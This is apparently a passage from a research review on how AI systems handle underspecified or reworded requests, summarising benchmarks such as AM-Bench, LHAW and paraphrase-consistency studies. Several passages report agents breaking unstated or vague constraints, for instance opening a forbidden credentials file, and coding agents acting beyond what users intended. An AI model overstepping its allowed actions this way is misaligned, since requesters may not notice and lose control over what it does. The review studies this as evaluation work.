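If someone asks for their downloads to be sorted into folders by date and then sees that folders by project would be better, the assistant should usually follow the later judgment. The right choice is less clear for Alice, another example from Carroll and colleagues. For the sake of her health, she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. Both instructions are clear, so the assistant could not decide which to follow by learning more about her wording.

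## Evidence: what requests leave out and which reading systems choose

Short requests work only if the system can fill in what they leave out. On the second view, it usually can, using context and general knowledge. On the third view, this is less certain, and the system must notice that a request is unclear before it can ask about it. Experiments since 2022 have tested both abilities, mostly with requests that researchers made unclear on purpose.

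### AmbiBench: choosing between two readings

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested people and language models on AmbiBench, a set of six simple labeling tasks. A participant saw a few sentences labeled X or Y and had to label the next one. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location, and either could be the reason for its label. With only one example of each label, participants needed an instruction to know which feature mattered.

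When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on all but one of the tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close. When the instruction left it out, people and many of the models scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The exception was negation, where people always labeled the sentences by whether they contained "not". The second view relies on shared expectations like this one, which help only if the requester has the expected feature in mind. These people would have misunderstood a requester who wanted the sentences labeled by their proper nouns.

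In another test, people and models got up to 20 labeled examples and no informative instruction. text-davinci-002 did better than people, but every model fell well short of an ideal reasoner, which would answer correctly once the examples ruled out one of the features. These models are long obsolete, and labeling sentences can't do damage. Newer benchmarks test agents that open files, call tools and sometimes break rules.

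### AM-Bench: unclear goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, has 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task comes as a full request and in six unclear versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are vague or missing. Context here means only the inputs, sources and operating details the agent needs. The constraints are what the agent may do and what it must leave alone.

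The researchers tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. They ran each one in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools, and repeated every combination three times, for 20,160 runs in total. A run is complete if it produces the required result by the required steps, compliant if it breaks no constraint, and successful if it is both. The researchers judged every run against the full request, including the parts the agent never saw.

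| Version of the request | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
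| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

An unclear goal lowered completion by an average of 57.2 points. Unclear context added about 66,600 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) to each run, probably because agents had to find and compare possible sources. Most of those runs still failed. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0.

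The constraint failures are also the easiest to miss. A requester who asks for the wrong thing, or for nothing in particular, can see that the result isn't what they wanted. But if an agent opens a forbidden credentials file while setting the right permissions, the permissions look fine. The requester would have to read the log of the agent's actions to find out that it opened the file.

The zero in the last row shows that the agents, which had tools that would break the restriction, didn't guess it when the request left it out. The study had no human participants for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether anyone could have guessed it. The goal scores have a similar problem, because an agent that writes a good summary of a file fails if the hidden task was to count its lines. The row for vague constraints is better evidence of poor judgment, because those requests indicated that some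 restriction applied and the agents still broke the rules in more than half of their runs.

The agents rarely asked about the gaps. In three of the harnesses, they asked for information or permission in an average of 8.5 to 10.7 percent of unclear runs, and in the fourth, NullClaw, they did so in 26.6 percent. They got no replies, but the researchers estimated that if every agent that asked had received the full request, success would have risen by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing and by 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. Since agents with full requests succeed about three-quarters of the time, these gains imply that agents asked in roughly 30 percent of runs without a goal but only about 4 percent of runs without constraints. An agent has trouble starting without a goal but can proceed as usual when only the constraints are missing.

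Success on full requests didn't guarantee good guesses on unclear ones either. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on full requests but the lowest on unclear ones, where Sol averaged 17.0 percent and Luna 13.6 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best on unclear requests, with an average of 24.8 percent, but even Flash was unreliable. It succeeded at least once in three tries on 39.9 percent of them, but all three times on only 11.0 percent.

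*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports similar behavior in DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. When instructions were harmless but underspecified, coding agents often acted on the wrong target or did more than the user intended.

### LHAW: which omissions matter

Some omissions do no harm because any competent agent will fill them in. Pu and colleagues sort omissions by running the experiment. For their LHAW benchmark, a language model picks out pieces of a complete request and rates how critical and how guessable each one is. The model then removes some of these pieces, and agents try the shortened request several times. The results put each omission into one of three classes:

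- An omission is outcome-critical if every attempt fails.
- It is divergent if some attempts succeed but the attempts end in different states.
- It is benign if every attempt reaches the same successful result.

Sometimes every attempt ends in the same "failure" because the shortened request is a valid request for something else. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", an agent that lists everyone has followed the request correctly. Pu and colleagues treat these cases as new tasks and discard them.

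Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 had outcome-critical omissions, 54 had divergent ones, 15 had benign ones, and 18 were new tasks. Agents reliably filled the gap only in the benign cases, about 6 percent of the total. This is weak evidence about ordinary requests, because the method favors removing details that are important and hard to guess. The classes also depend on the agents, since an outcome-critical omission could be benign for a better agent or one that looks in the right folder.

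The final benchmark has 285 shortened requests, including 100 based on MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the original MCP-Atlas tasks at least once in three tries, but it solved only 47 percent of the shortened ones. The other four models solved between 39 and 46 percent. The models solved 31 to 37 percent of requests that lacked a constraint, but 75 to 92 percent of those that lacked background such as jargon or business knowledge. The percentages suggest that only 12 requests lacked background. Still, the results fit the second view's claim that general knowledge can replace a good deal of explanation, while a particular requester's budget or cutoff date is much harder to guess.

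Pu and colleagues also gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions, which in itself suggests that questions are welcome. GPT-5.2 used it in 81 to 97 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0 to 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat selective about when to ask, with 0.99 questions per run when the omission was outcome-critical and the user was waiting to help, but 0.22 when the omission was benign and the user was a busy executive.

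Pu and colleagues warn that vague wording can be worse than an obvious gap. An agent that reads "the file" may confidently pick the wrong one, but if the request mentions no file, the agent may realize that it needs to ask. In *AM-Bench*, however, missing information lowered success more than vague information did. The two findings are compatible, at least for goals. The AM-Bench agents did worse without a goal than with a vague one, but they also asked about a missing goal far more often. If every question were answered, estimated success would be 36.6 percent with a missing goal and 31.6 percent with a vague one.

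### When ten answers agree

A system could try to detect ambiguity by answering the same request several times. If the answers differ, the request presumably has more than one reading, and the system can ask which one the requester meant. Several code-writing tools use this method.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that a model often writes programs that behave identically even when the task description is unclear. The study used three versions of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises: one with ambiguous descriptions, one with incomplete descriptions and one with contradictory descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs for every exercise. Depending on the model and the version, all ten programs gave the same output on every test input for 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the exercises.

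For 23 to 55 percent of the unclear exercises, all the programs agreed and were wrong. This also happened for 10 to 16 percent of the original exercises, which were supposed to be clear. One of these asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number.

The downloads folder shows why agreement between a system's answers is a poor sign that a request is clear. Half of the people who type "clean up my downloads" want their files sorted, and the rest want something else. If a system chose each goal as often as people have it, it would give ten identical answers in a row about one time in a thousand. If it always chose sorting, all ten answers would match and still be wrong for half of the people. Agreement therefore measures how consistently the model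 chooses one reading, which may have little to do with how many readings the request has.

Disagreement is still useful when it occurs, and unclear descriptions did make the programs disagree more on average. But a tool that relies on disagreement asks nothing when the model is confidently wrong. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini. It returned a wrong program without asking any questions 23 percent of the time on the ambiguous exercises and 50 percent of the time on the contradictory ones. Its questions could also miss the misreading, because they came from differences between the model's own programs. If two programs share a wrong reading and differ only in how they treat an empty list, the tool will ask about empty lists.

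Taking more samples helps only a little. With 25 programs per exercise, each model's programs still all matched on 23.8 to 61.6 percent of the unclear exercises. Ten identical programs are weak evidence because they show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the model would write a different program less than about 26 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to below 1 percent would take 300 samples per exercise, which would cost about $391 for all 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

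Context helped more than extra samples did. The problem descriptions in HumanEval include example inputs with their correct outputs. When other researchers made these descriptions unclear, Claude's chance of writing at least one correct program in ten attempts fell by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 33.4 points on the ambiguous MBPP exercises. Richter and Papadakis think the examples partly made up for the unclear wording, as one would expect if the second view is right.

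Another way to detect ambiguity is to ask the model whether a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognize ambiguity when asked to judge it, but don't reliably show this when they simply answer the question. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This fits poorly with the second view, because the extra context apparently made the models more confident even when a question was still unclear.

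### Well-sourced answers to a different question

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, began by looking at what people leave out when they use one. Three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks and shared the questions that they had to rewrite to get a satisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. In 45 percent of these cases the first question lacked scope, such as a place or time period. In 37 percent it lacked a precise technical term, and in 33 percent a preference about the answer. (Some questions lacked more than one.)

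Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from three sets of research questions. They tested three agents and scored each answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the original question. Removing all three kinds lowered scores by 60 to 65 percent on one set and by 26 to 53 percent on the other two. Removing the scope or the technical terms lowered scores more than removing preferences did.

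The share of citations that supported the agents' claims didn't fall significantly, so checking the sources wouldn't have alerted a reader. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. This is hard to call a failure of inference, because the shortened question was about the drug in general.

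The agents could still have pointed out that the question was broad. The table shows how often they did so when all three kinds of information were missing, as a range across the three sets of questions:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
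| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Answers that stated an assumption usually lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious. If so, the comparison doesn't mean that stating assumptions is harmful. A reader who sees "assuming you mean lung bleeding" knows to ask again if that assumption is wrong.

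### Choosing what to predict

The newest models do much better when told what a result is for. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk. In one setting, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. They need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. But the records include children whose cases were investigated and whose families may then have received help. A program trained on all the records can rate a child who needed help, and got it, as low risk. One solution is to train only on the cases that nobody investigated, as long as the records contain enough information to make them comparable to the investigated cases.

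The basic request described the setting and the data without specifying which risk to predict. Another version added a plain description of how investigations affect later reports and how workers would use the predictions. Zhang and Coston made similar requests about a healthcare program and a job-training program. The newer models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows how often the code predicted the intended risk or outcome:

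| Setting | Six earlier models, basic request | Five newer models, basic request | Earlier models, with description | Newer models, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

General knowledge alone was not enough for most of these requests. Fable 5.1 got all 30 of its job-training programs right but only 7 of its 30 child-welfare programs. The job-training data come from a famous study that researchers often use to teach this problem, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned about it in training. When given a short description of the context, the newer models were almost always right, even though the description only implied the exact target. The dispute over models this capable is therefore mainly about whether they have the context they need.

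Of the newer models' responses to the basic child-welfare request, 57 percent mentioned that investigations affect the outcomes but contained code that didn't correct for this. Most of these responses (63 out of 86) included an explicit warning. GPT-6 Astra's response, for example, described the predictions as risk under past screening practices, not risk without services. A response like this is a fairly good answer to an ambiguous request because the requester can see which reading the model chose, but it doesn't help a county office that runs the code without reading the explanation.

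### Requirements that nobody writes down

Someone who writes standing instructions for a chatbot has to anticipate thousands of conversations, so they will almost inevitably leave something out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three chatbot jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They tested how often models met requirements that the prompt left out.

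In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The share was 70.7 percent for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travelers about the weather. Developers are also likely to forget these situational requirements. Of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts, the models would have met 65.2 percent without any instruction, so developers were often specifying things the models already did.

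A developer who leaves a requirement unstated because the model already meets it may lose that behavior when the model is updated. When prompts didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to write them after OpenAI updated it between May and August 2024. Across all the updates in the study, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

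Performance fell by as much as 19 percent as the prompts listed more requirements, so stating everything can make results worse. The models in this study were GPT-4o, o3-mini and versions of Llama 3, and current models are probably better both at guessing requirements and at following long lists. It still seems sound to focus a prompt on what the model would otherwise get wrong. Developers have to test the model to find out what that is, because intuition about what needs saying was evidently not very good.

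### Requests that say too much

Extra detail can mislead a system too. A nurse might tell a hospital robot to get medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and give it to the patient. On the way, the robot meets the patient in the hallway. If it treats every step as a requirement, it will go past the patient to the empty room and then come back, even though the nurse only wanted the patient to have the medication.

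If the system takes an overspecified request like this literally, it rules out results that the requester would accept. The system again has to infer the goal, this time by working out which words matter.

The hospital example comes from *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026). The researchers asked 61 people to describe a task for a hospital robot and then list the steps. Their software removed any step that a later step implied. For instance, the robot can't deliver ibuprofen without picking it up first, so "grab the ibuprofen" was unnecessary. Participants could then restore any step that mattered to them. For tasks participants made up, the average list shrank from 5.9 steps to 3.1 and grew back only to 3.2. For a task the researchers assigned, it shrank from 9.5 steps to 4.5, and participants then cut it to 3.9.

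Li and Porfirio think people restored few steps because they agreed with the software. That is plausible, but people also tend to accept whatever a program suggests, especially when no real patient is waiting. The software removes steps that the robot could work out, but those steps may still matter. Perhaps the nurse wanted the patient to be in bed before taking the medication, which only the nurse would know.

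Words about order can also be misleading. In the assigned task, the patient had to end up with ibuprofen and the doctor with an X-ray file, in either order. Yet 77 percent of participants given this task used words such as "then" or "next", compared with 23 percent of those who made up their own task. Some participants may have chosen an order themselves, but a robot that treated every "then" as a requirement would often follow an order the task didn't need. In a companion paper, *Capturing and Shaping Human-Robot Intent Expression*, Li and Porfirio (2026) argue that understanding should be a shared responsibility, with the interface helping people reshape their requests.

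A system that observes people's plans has the same difficulty telling goals from mere steps. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave small open models part of a person's list of goals and the plan the person expected the system to follow, then asked the models to name the hidden goals. A plan is strong evidence of goals, but it also produces side effects. If someone's plan for paying the rent uses a credit card, the card might be essential to them (because their checking account is nearly empty) or just a habit.

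None of the models asked questions unprompted, but the prompts gave them little reason to, since they told the models to name the goals. Qwen3.5-27B did best, finding exactly the right hidden goals in 56 percent of problems about planetary rovers but only 15 percent of problems about satellites. Mistral Small added goals that the person didn't have in 82 percent of its answers about stacking blocks. When the researchers told the models to ask questions first and had another model answer as the user, Gemma 4 improved from 18 to 55 percent on the block problems, but Qwen became slightly worse in some areas. Both models also invented extra goals more often, perhaps because the simulated user sometimes gave them wrong information.

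### Deleted words and real omissions

Most of these experiments start with a complete task and remove or blur part of it. This gives researchers a correct answer to score against, but the resulting gaps may not resemble the ones people leave. People often leave out a detail because it seems obvious, and then the system may be able to guess it too. If so, the benchmarks make systems look worse than they are, particularly LHAW, which favors details that are hard to guess. But people also leave out things they never thought of, or information they wrongly believe the system has. Those gaps could be harder to fill than the artificial ones, because the request contains no hint of them.

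Deleting a constraint also changes what silence means. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 people who ask an agent to clean up a folder need it to keep their tax files, and 90 of those 100 say so. The other 900 have no tax files to worry about. A request that doesn't mention tax files then comes from one of 910 people, and only 10 of them, about 1 percent, have the hidden constraint. An agent that takes silence to mean "no constraint" will be right 99 percent of the time. If a benchmark instead takes requests that mention tax files and deletes the mention, every request has the hidden constraint, and the same agent is wrong every time. (A 1 percent chance of losing someone's tax files may still justify a question, or at least a backup.)

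The questions that Wen and colleagues collected come closer to real omissions, but they came from three people who shared only the questions that needed rewriting. They therefore don't show how often a first attempt is good enough. As with the Midjourney prompts, it is also unclear whether people had the added details in mind from the start or thought of them only after seeing a result.

Better data would start with a random sample of ordinary requests, including ones that went well. Before the system acts, each requester would privately write down what they want, what else they would accept and what must not happen. Other people, given the same files and earlier conversation as the system, would guess the goal and say how sure they are. Several systems would do the same. After using the result for a while, the requester would judge it and report whether they had changed their mind about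 what they wanted.

If both people and systems guessed the goal, leaving it unsaid only saved effort, as the second view claims. If people guessed it and systems didn't, the systems need to get better at inferring goals. If nobody could guess it, the information wasn't in the wording or the context, and a good system should have been unsure and asked. The share of requesters who changed their minds would show how often the fifth view is right. Writing a goal down may make people think it through more than they normally would, so some requesters should skip that step and only judge the results.

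## Evidence: whether rewording a request changes the result

A complete request can still go wrong if the system reacts to the phrasing instead of the goal. An ideal listener wouldn't do this, since adding paraphrases to the downloads example left H(G|E) unchanged. "Remove duplicate downloads" and "delete the extra copies in downloads" should therefore produce the same folder. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether rewording a request changes what real systems do, and their results seem to contradict one another.

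### A definition of intent comprehension

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, say that a model understands a requester's intent if it meets two conditions:

- Consistency: if two prompts express the same intent, the model gives each possible response with the same probability to both.
- Sensitivity: if two prompts express different intents, those probabilities differ.

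They call the goal the "intent" and the wording the "prompt". They compare probabilities because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In a more practical version of the definition, an evaluator decides which prompts share an intent and which differences between responses matter, so "three" and "3" can count as the same answer.

Neither condition requires the answer to be right. A model whose training data ended in 2020 might describe the 2023 economy wrongly but give the same description however the request is worded. Kunievsky and Evans count this as understanding the question, which seems fair, because the error comes from missing facts rather than from misreading the request.

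### Splitting the variance

To measure comprehension, they ask a model several related questions, each in several wordings, and repeat every wording many times. They then split the variance of the answers into three parts:

total variance = variance between goals + variance between wordings of one goal + variance between repeated answers to one wording

Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add to 1. The intent share should be high, and the share due to wording, called articulation sensitivity, should be close to zero. The residual share covers chance and the model's uncertainty.

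Suppose a model estimates how many minutes it takes to sort 200 files by hand, and how many for 300. It gets each question in two wordings and answers each wording twice:

| Goal | Wording | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 200 files | "How many minutes does it take to sort 200 files?" | 8, 14 | 11 |
| Time for 200 files | "I have 200 files to sort. How many minutes is that?" | 16, 22 | 19 |
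| Time for 300 files | First wording, with 300 | 18, 24 | 21 |
| Time for 300 files | Second wording, with 300 | 26, 32 | 29 |

The overall average is 20. The two goals average 15 and 25, each 5 away from 20, so the variance between goals is 5² = 25. Each wording's average is 4 away from its goal's average, which adds 16, and each answer is 3 away from its wording's average, which adds 9. The total variance is 50, with 50 percent from the goal, 32 percent from the wording and 18 percent from differences between answers to the same wording.

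These shares depend on which goals the researcher picks. If the second question were about a much bigger folder and every answer to it were 90 minutes higher, the intent share would rise to 99 percent, even though rewording would still move the estimate by 8 minutes. Comparing two models on the same questions is therefore reasonable, but comparing one subject with another, as Kunievsky and Evans also do, is risky.

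### Results for five models

The experiment used estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had 12 versions with different goals, 10 wordings and 25 responses per wording. (The paper mentions "24 questions across five domains", which is ambiguous, but the total of 1,772,492 responses fits only 24 in each domain.)

To reword each question, Kunievsky and Evans translated it through a chain of very different languages and back into English. They used a language model to remove versions whose meaning had changed, then kept a varied set of the rest.

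In LLaMA 3B and 8B, the two smallest models, differences in intent accounted for about 20 percent of the variance. In Gemma 12B, Gemma 27B and LLaMA 70B, they accounted for about 50 percent. Size alone didn't explain this, because Gemma 12B did nearly as well as LLaMA 70B. Three individual questions show how much the split can vary:

| Model | Question | Intent | Wording | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
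| LLaMA 3B | Bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at various times | 3% | 4% | 93% |
| LLaMA 70B | Daily waiting time, in various situations | 76% | 14% | 9% |
| Gemma 27B | Monthly hours a city's planning department spends on various tasks | 16% | 69% | 14% |

In the last case, some wordings of a question about event coordination produced answers of around 40 hours, and others more than 100. The question didn't name the city, so nobody could know the right figure, and the model may have relied on hints in the phrasing. Wording probably matters less when a question has a definite answer.

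The larger models reacted more to both intent and wording. Wording also accounted for a larger share of the variance explained by the two factors in the larger models than in the smaller ones. The smaller models' answers were mostly noise, so their lower share doesn't mean they understood better. Still, the result counts against the idea that sensitivity to phrasing simply fades as models grow.

### What the definition leaves out

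The definition allows many wordings for one goal but gives each prompt exactly one intent, so it doesn't cover "clean up my downloads", which people type with three different goals. As with the ten identical programs, consistent answers to such a request don't show that the system found the right goal.

One fix is to assign each wording a probability distribution over intents instead of a single intent. Two wordings are then equivalent if a good listener would infer the same distribution from both. Suppose 80 percent of people who write "tidy my downloads" want their files sorted, compared with 50 percent of those who write "clean up my downloads". The requests look like paraphrases but are not equivalent, and a system has less reason to ask a clarifying question after "tidy".

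Tone can also be evidence of what a person wants. Someone who writes "quick cleanup of downloads pls, running late" probably wants fewer interruptions than someone who writes three careful sentences. A system that responded to this difference would have a higher articulation share, even though it would serve both people better.

The sensitivity condition has its own difficulty, because different questions can have the same answer. A good model answers 4 to both "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 10 − 6?" Kunievsky and Evans handle such cases by defining intent as the responses the requester wants. They add that two prompts share an intent if they reliably get the same distribution of responses from the model. Taken literally, this is circular, because the model's own responses would determine which prompts share an intent, and every model would pass. The version with an outside evaluator avoids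 this problem.

Even careful paraphrases sometimes change the goal slightly. When two people checked 200 of the translated wordings, at least one of them thought the intent had changed in 25 cases. Kunievsky and Evans argue that this affects all five models alike. But a stronger model is more likely to detect a small change in meaning, so imperfect paraphrases could count against the stronger models.

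Automatic checks can miss changes in meaning. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robot instructions, includes a rewording that used "drop" where the original called for careful placement. A standard similarity measure gave the rewording 0.93 out of 1, but a language model acting as judge rejected it. The model was right to reject it, since the object was a bowl in at least some of these tasks.

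### Formatting and scoring

Much of the early concern about phrasing came from changes in formatting rather than wording. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), whose work Kunievsky and Evans summarize, varied features such as punctuation, spacing and capitalization. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats, and neither larger models nor worked examples removed the effect.

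*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the sensitivity in such studies to the scoring. Many multiple-choice tests count the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, instead of having it write one, and formatting affects those probabilities. With this scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged Gemma's written answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

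*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that the problem persists, but it concerns the same kind of test. The researchers trained one small model on English text and another on the same text after translating it into Spanish and back. Although both models had seen the same facts, the first scored 2.3 points higher on a set of easy science questions. The researchers then reworded the answer options, but not the questions, and scored each option by its most probable phrasing. This method, called ParaEval, cut the gap to 0.1 points.

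Janeiro and colleagues found similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, so even large models favor familiar phrases when a test has them rate fixed strings of text. That is a good reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't mean that rewording a request will change what a system does. When English and Spanish models wrote their own answers to the easy science questions, they scored nearly the same, at 33.1 and 33.2 percent.

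*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that model judges gave inconsistent verdicts when their instructions were reworded. Human annotators rated those instructions only 76 out of 100 for equivalence, however, so some of the inconsistency may reflect differences in meaning. To guard against this weakness in model judges, Hua and colleagues compared their judge with people and found close agreement.

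### Steady averages, changing answers

For 27 percent of the questions in the human check by Hua and colleagues, the model's answer was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. The average hardly changed because gains on some questions canceled losses on others.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, studied this directly. They reworded questions from four benchmarks and tested 13 models, none of them from 2026. Each answer to a factual question counted as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The results for GPT-4.1 are typical of the stronger models:

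| Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Original verdict differed from the majority | Any disagreement between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | +0.1 points | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.2 points | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.4 points | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | −3.5 points | 4.9% | 7.7% |

For about one in seven SimpleQA questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the usual verdict across all the wordings. A person who asks one question gets one answer, so this figure is more useful to them than average accuracy, which would suggest that wording made no difference.

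Faghih and colleagues also told models to reword each question before answering. Six of the seven models then got more answers right, partly because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5 answered 12 percent of questions correctly, up from 9 percent, but it also answered 68 percent incorrectly, up from 40 percent.

### Law exams and medical questions

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on models' scores on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eight models answered 1,037 questions under three sets of instructions. One asked for the answer, one told the model to act as an expert and follow a set method, and one required a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and no model's accuracy changed significantly.

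But Ku varied only the instructions around the questions, not the questions themselves. GPT-5 also made so few mistakes that different instructions could hardly have improved its score. The two small models, at 57 and 63 percent, had plenty of room to change, but their average scores barely changed either. Since Ku compared overall accuracy, individual answers may still have changed, as they did for Faghih and colleagues.

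Chance can easily look like sensitivity to wording. On a single exam of 77 questions, one of those small models improved from 53 to 70 percent when it was told to answer with only a letter, but the difference disappeared on the larger set.

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) found a much more worrying pattern with medical questions, where models mostly coped with synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. One model correctly diagnosed a 72-year-old smoker with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but chose fluid in the lungs when the question was restructured.

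The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several specialized medical models, all far weaker than GPT-5. Some of the rewordings are also doubtful. One of Alkaeed's example synonym swaps replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". A model that changes its answer after that swap may have read the question correctly.

The effect can disappear when rewordings are filtered more strictly. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes dilemmas in which a model must attend first to either a living being or an object. The researchers kept only the rewordings that two other models approved on four criteria, which left 262 of 285. Across those, they detected no reliable shift in the choices of the four models they tested.

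The studies differ in their models, their scoring and what they reworded, so they can't show how much each factor matters. But the largest effects come from weak models or from tests that score the probability a model assigns to fixed text. When strong models write their own answers, their average scores stay fairly stable across rewordings, though individual results change more.

### Agents

An agent has more chances to go wrong, because a slight misreading at the start can affect every later step. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) makes this point and adds that most robustness studies of agents have varied parts of the system, such as templates and tool interfaces, rather than the requester's wording.

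In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models five rewordings of each task, in the style of hurried users who make typos and skip words. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on 26 tasks at a simulated airline service desk. Several models did markedly worse on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files.

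They suggest that rewording does less damage at the airline desk because only a few actions are valid there. An agent on the open web that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search and never return. A smaller study, *From History to State* (2026), loosely fits this explanation. Rewording lowered an agent's success from 76.8 to 72.2 percent in a simulated online shop, but only from 89.6 to 89.1 percent on simulated household tasks.

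Some of the GAIA rewordings may have changed the difficulty. One sample task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded task is to find the population of Paris, which removes the agent's first step. The robustness score is also capped at 1, so it can't show when rewording helped.

The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues call the improvement in the latest models generally modest. By contrast, most models already recovered well from technical faults such as tool timeouts.

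### Whether better models will remove the problem

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to prompts among the limitations that have lasted through every generation of OpenAI's GPT models. The review relies on published documents and didn't test the models. However, Faghih and colleagues found that, across six sizes of the Qwen 3 model, larger versions were more consistent, as were versions that reasoned at length before answering.

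In theory, a good enough model could treat two wordings alike if they carry the same information about the goal. Better models could therefore remove the effect of wording alone, but not the ambiguity of a request like "clean up my downloads".

A decisive experiment would need natural paraphrases. Researchers could show people a folder before and after someone tidied it, without describing the change, and ask each to write a request that would produce that change. Other people would read each request and pick the matching folder from several. Agents from several generations would then carry out every request many times on copies of the original folder. The tasks would have to be hard enough that even the best agents sometimes failed.

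The repetitions are essential because an agent's results vary even when the wording stays the same. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every run, two runs of the same wording will differ in outcome 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Only disagreement beyond that is an effect of wording. Rabanser and colleagues found that outcomes still varied between identical runs when a model was set to choose its most probable output.

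The important comparison is between requests that nearly all readers matched to the same folder. If the extra disagreement on those requests shrinks toward zero with each model generation, better models are removing the problem, but if it persists, developers will have to train for consistency directly. Where readers picked different folders, the wording left the goal open, and an agent that treated every such request alike would be ignoring a reason to ask for clarification.

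## Whether a system that knows what was meant will do it

Better inference, clarifying questions and clearer wording all help a system work out what the requester wants, but the system still has to act on that. Writers on the long-term risks of AI worry that a very capable system could carry out a loosely worded goal in a way that does enormous harm. They have argued for almost twenty years about whether this danger goes away once the system can tell what people mean.

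### Wishes that come true as worded

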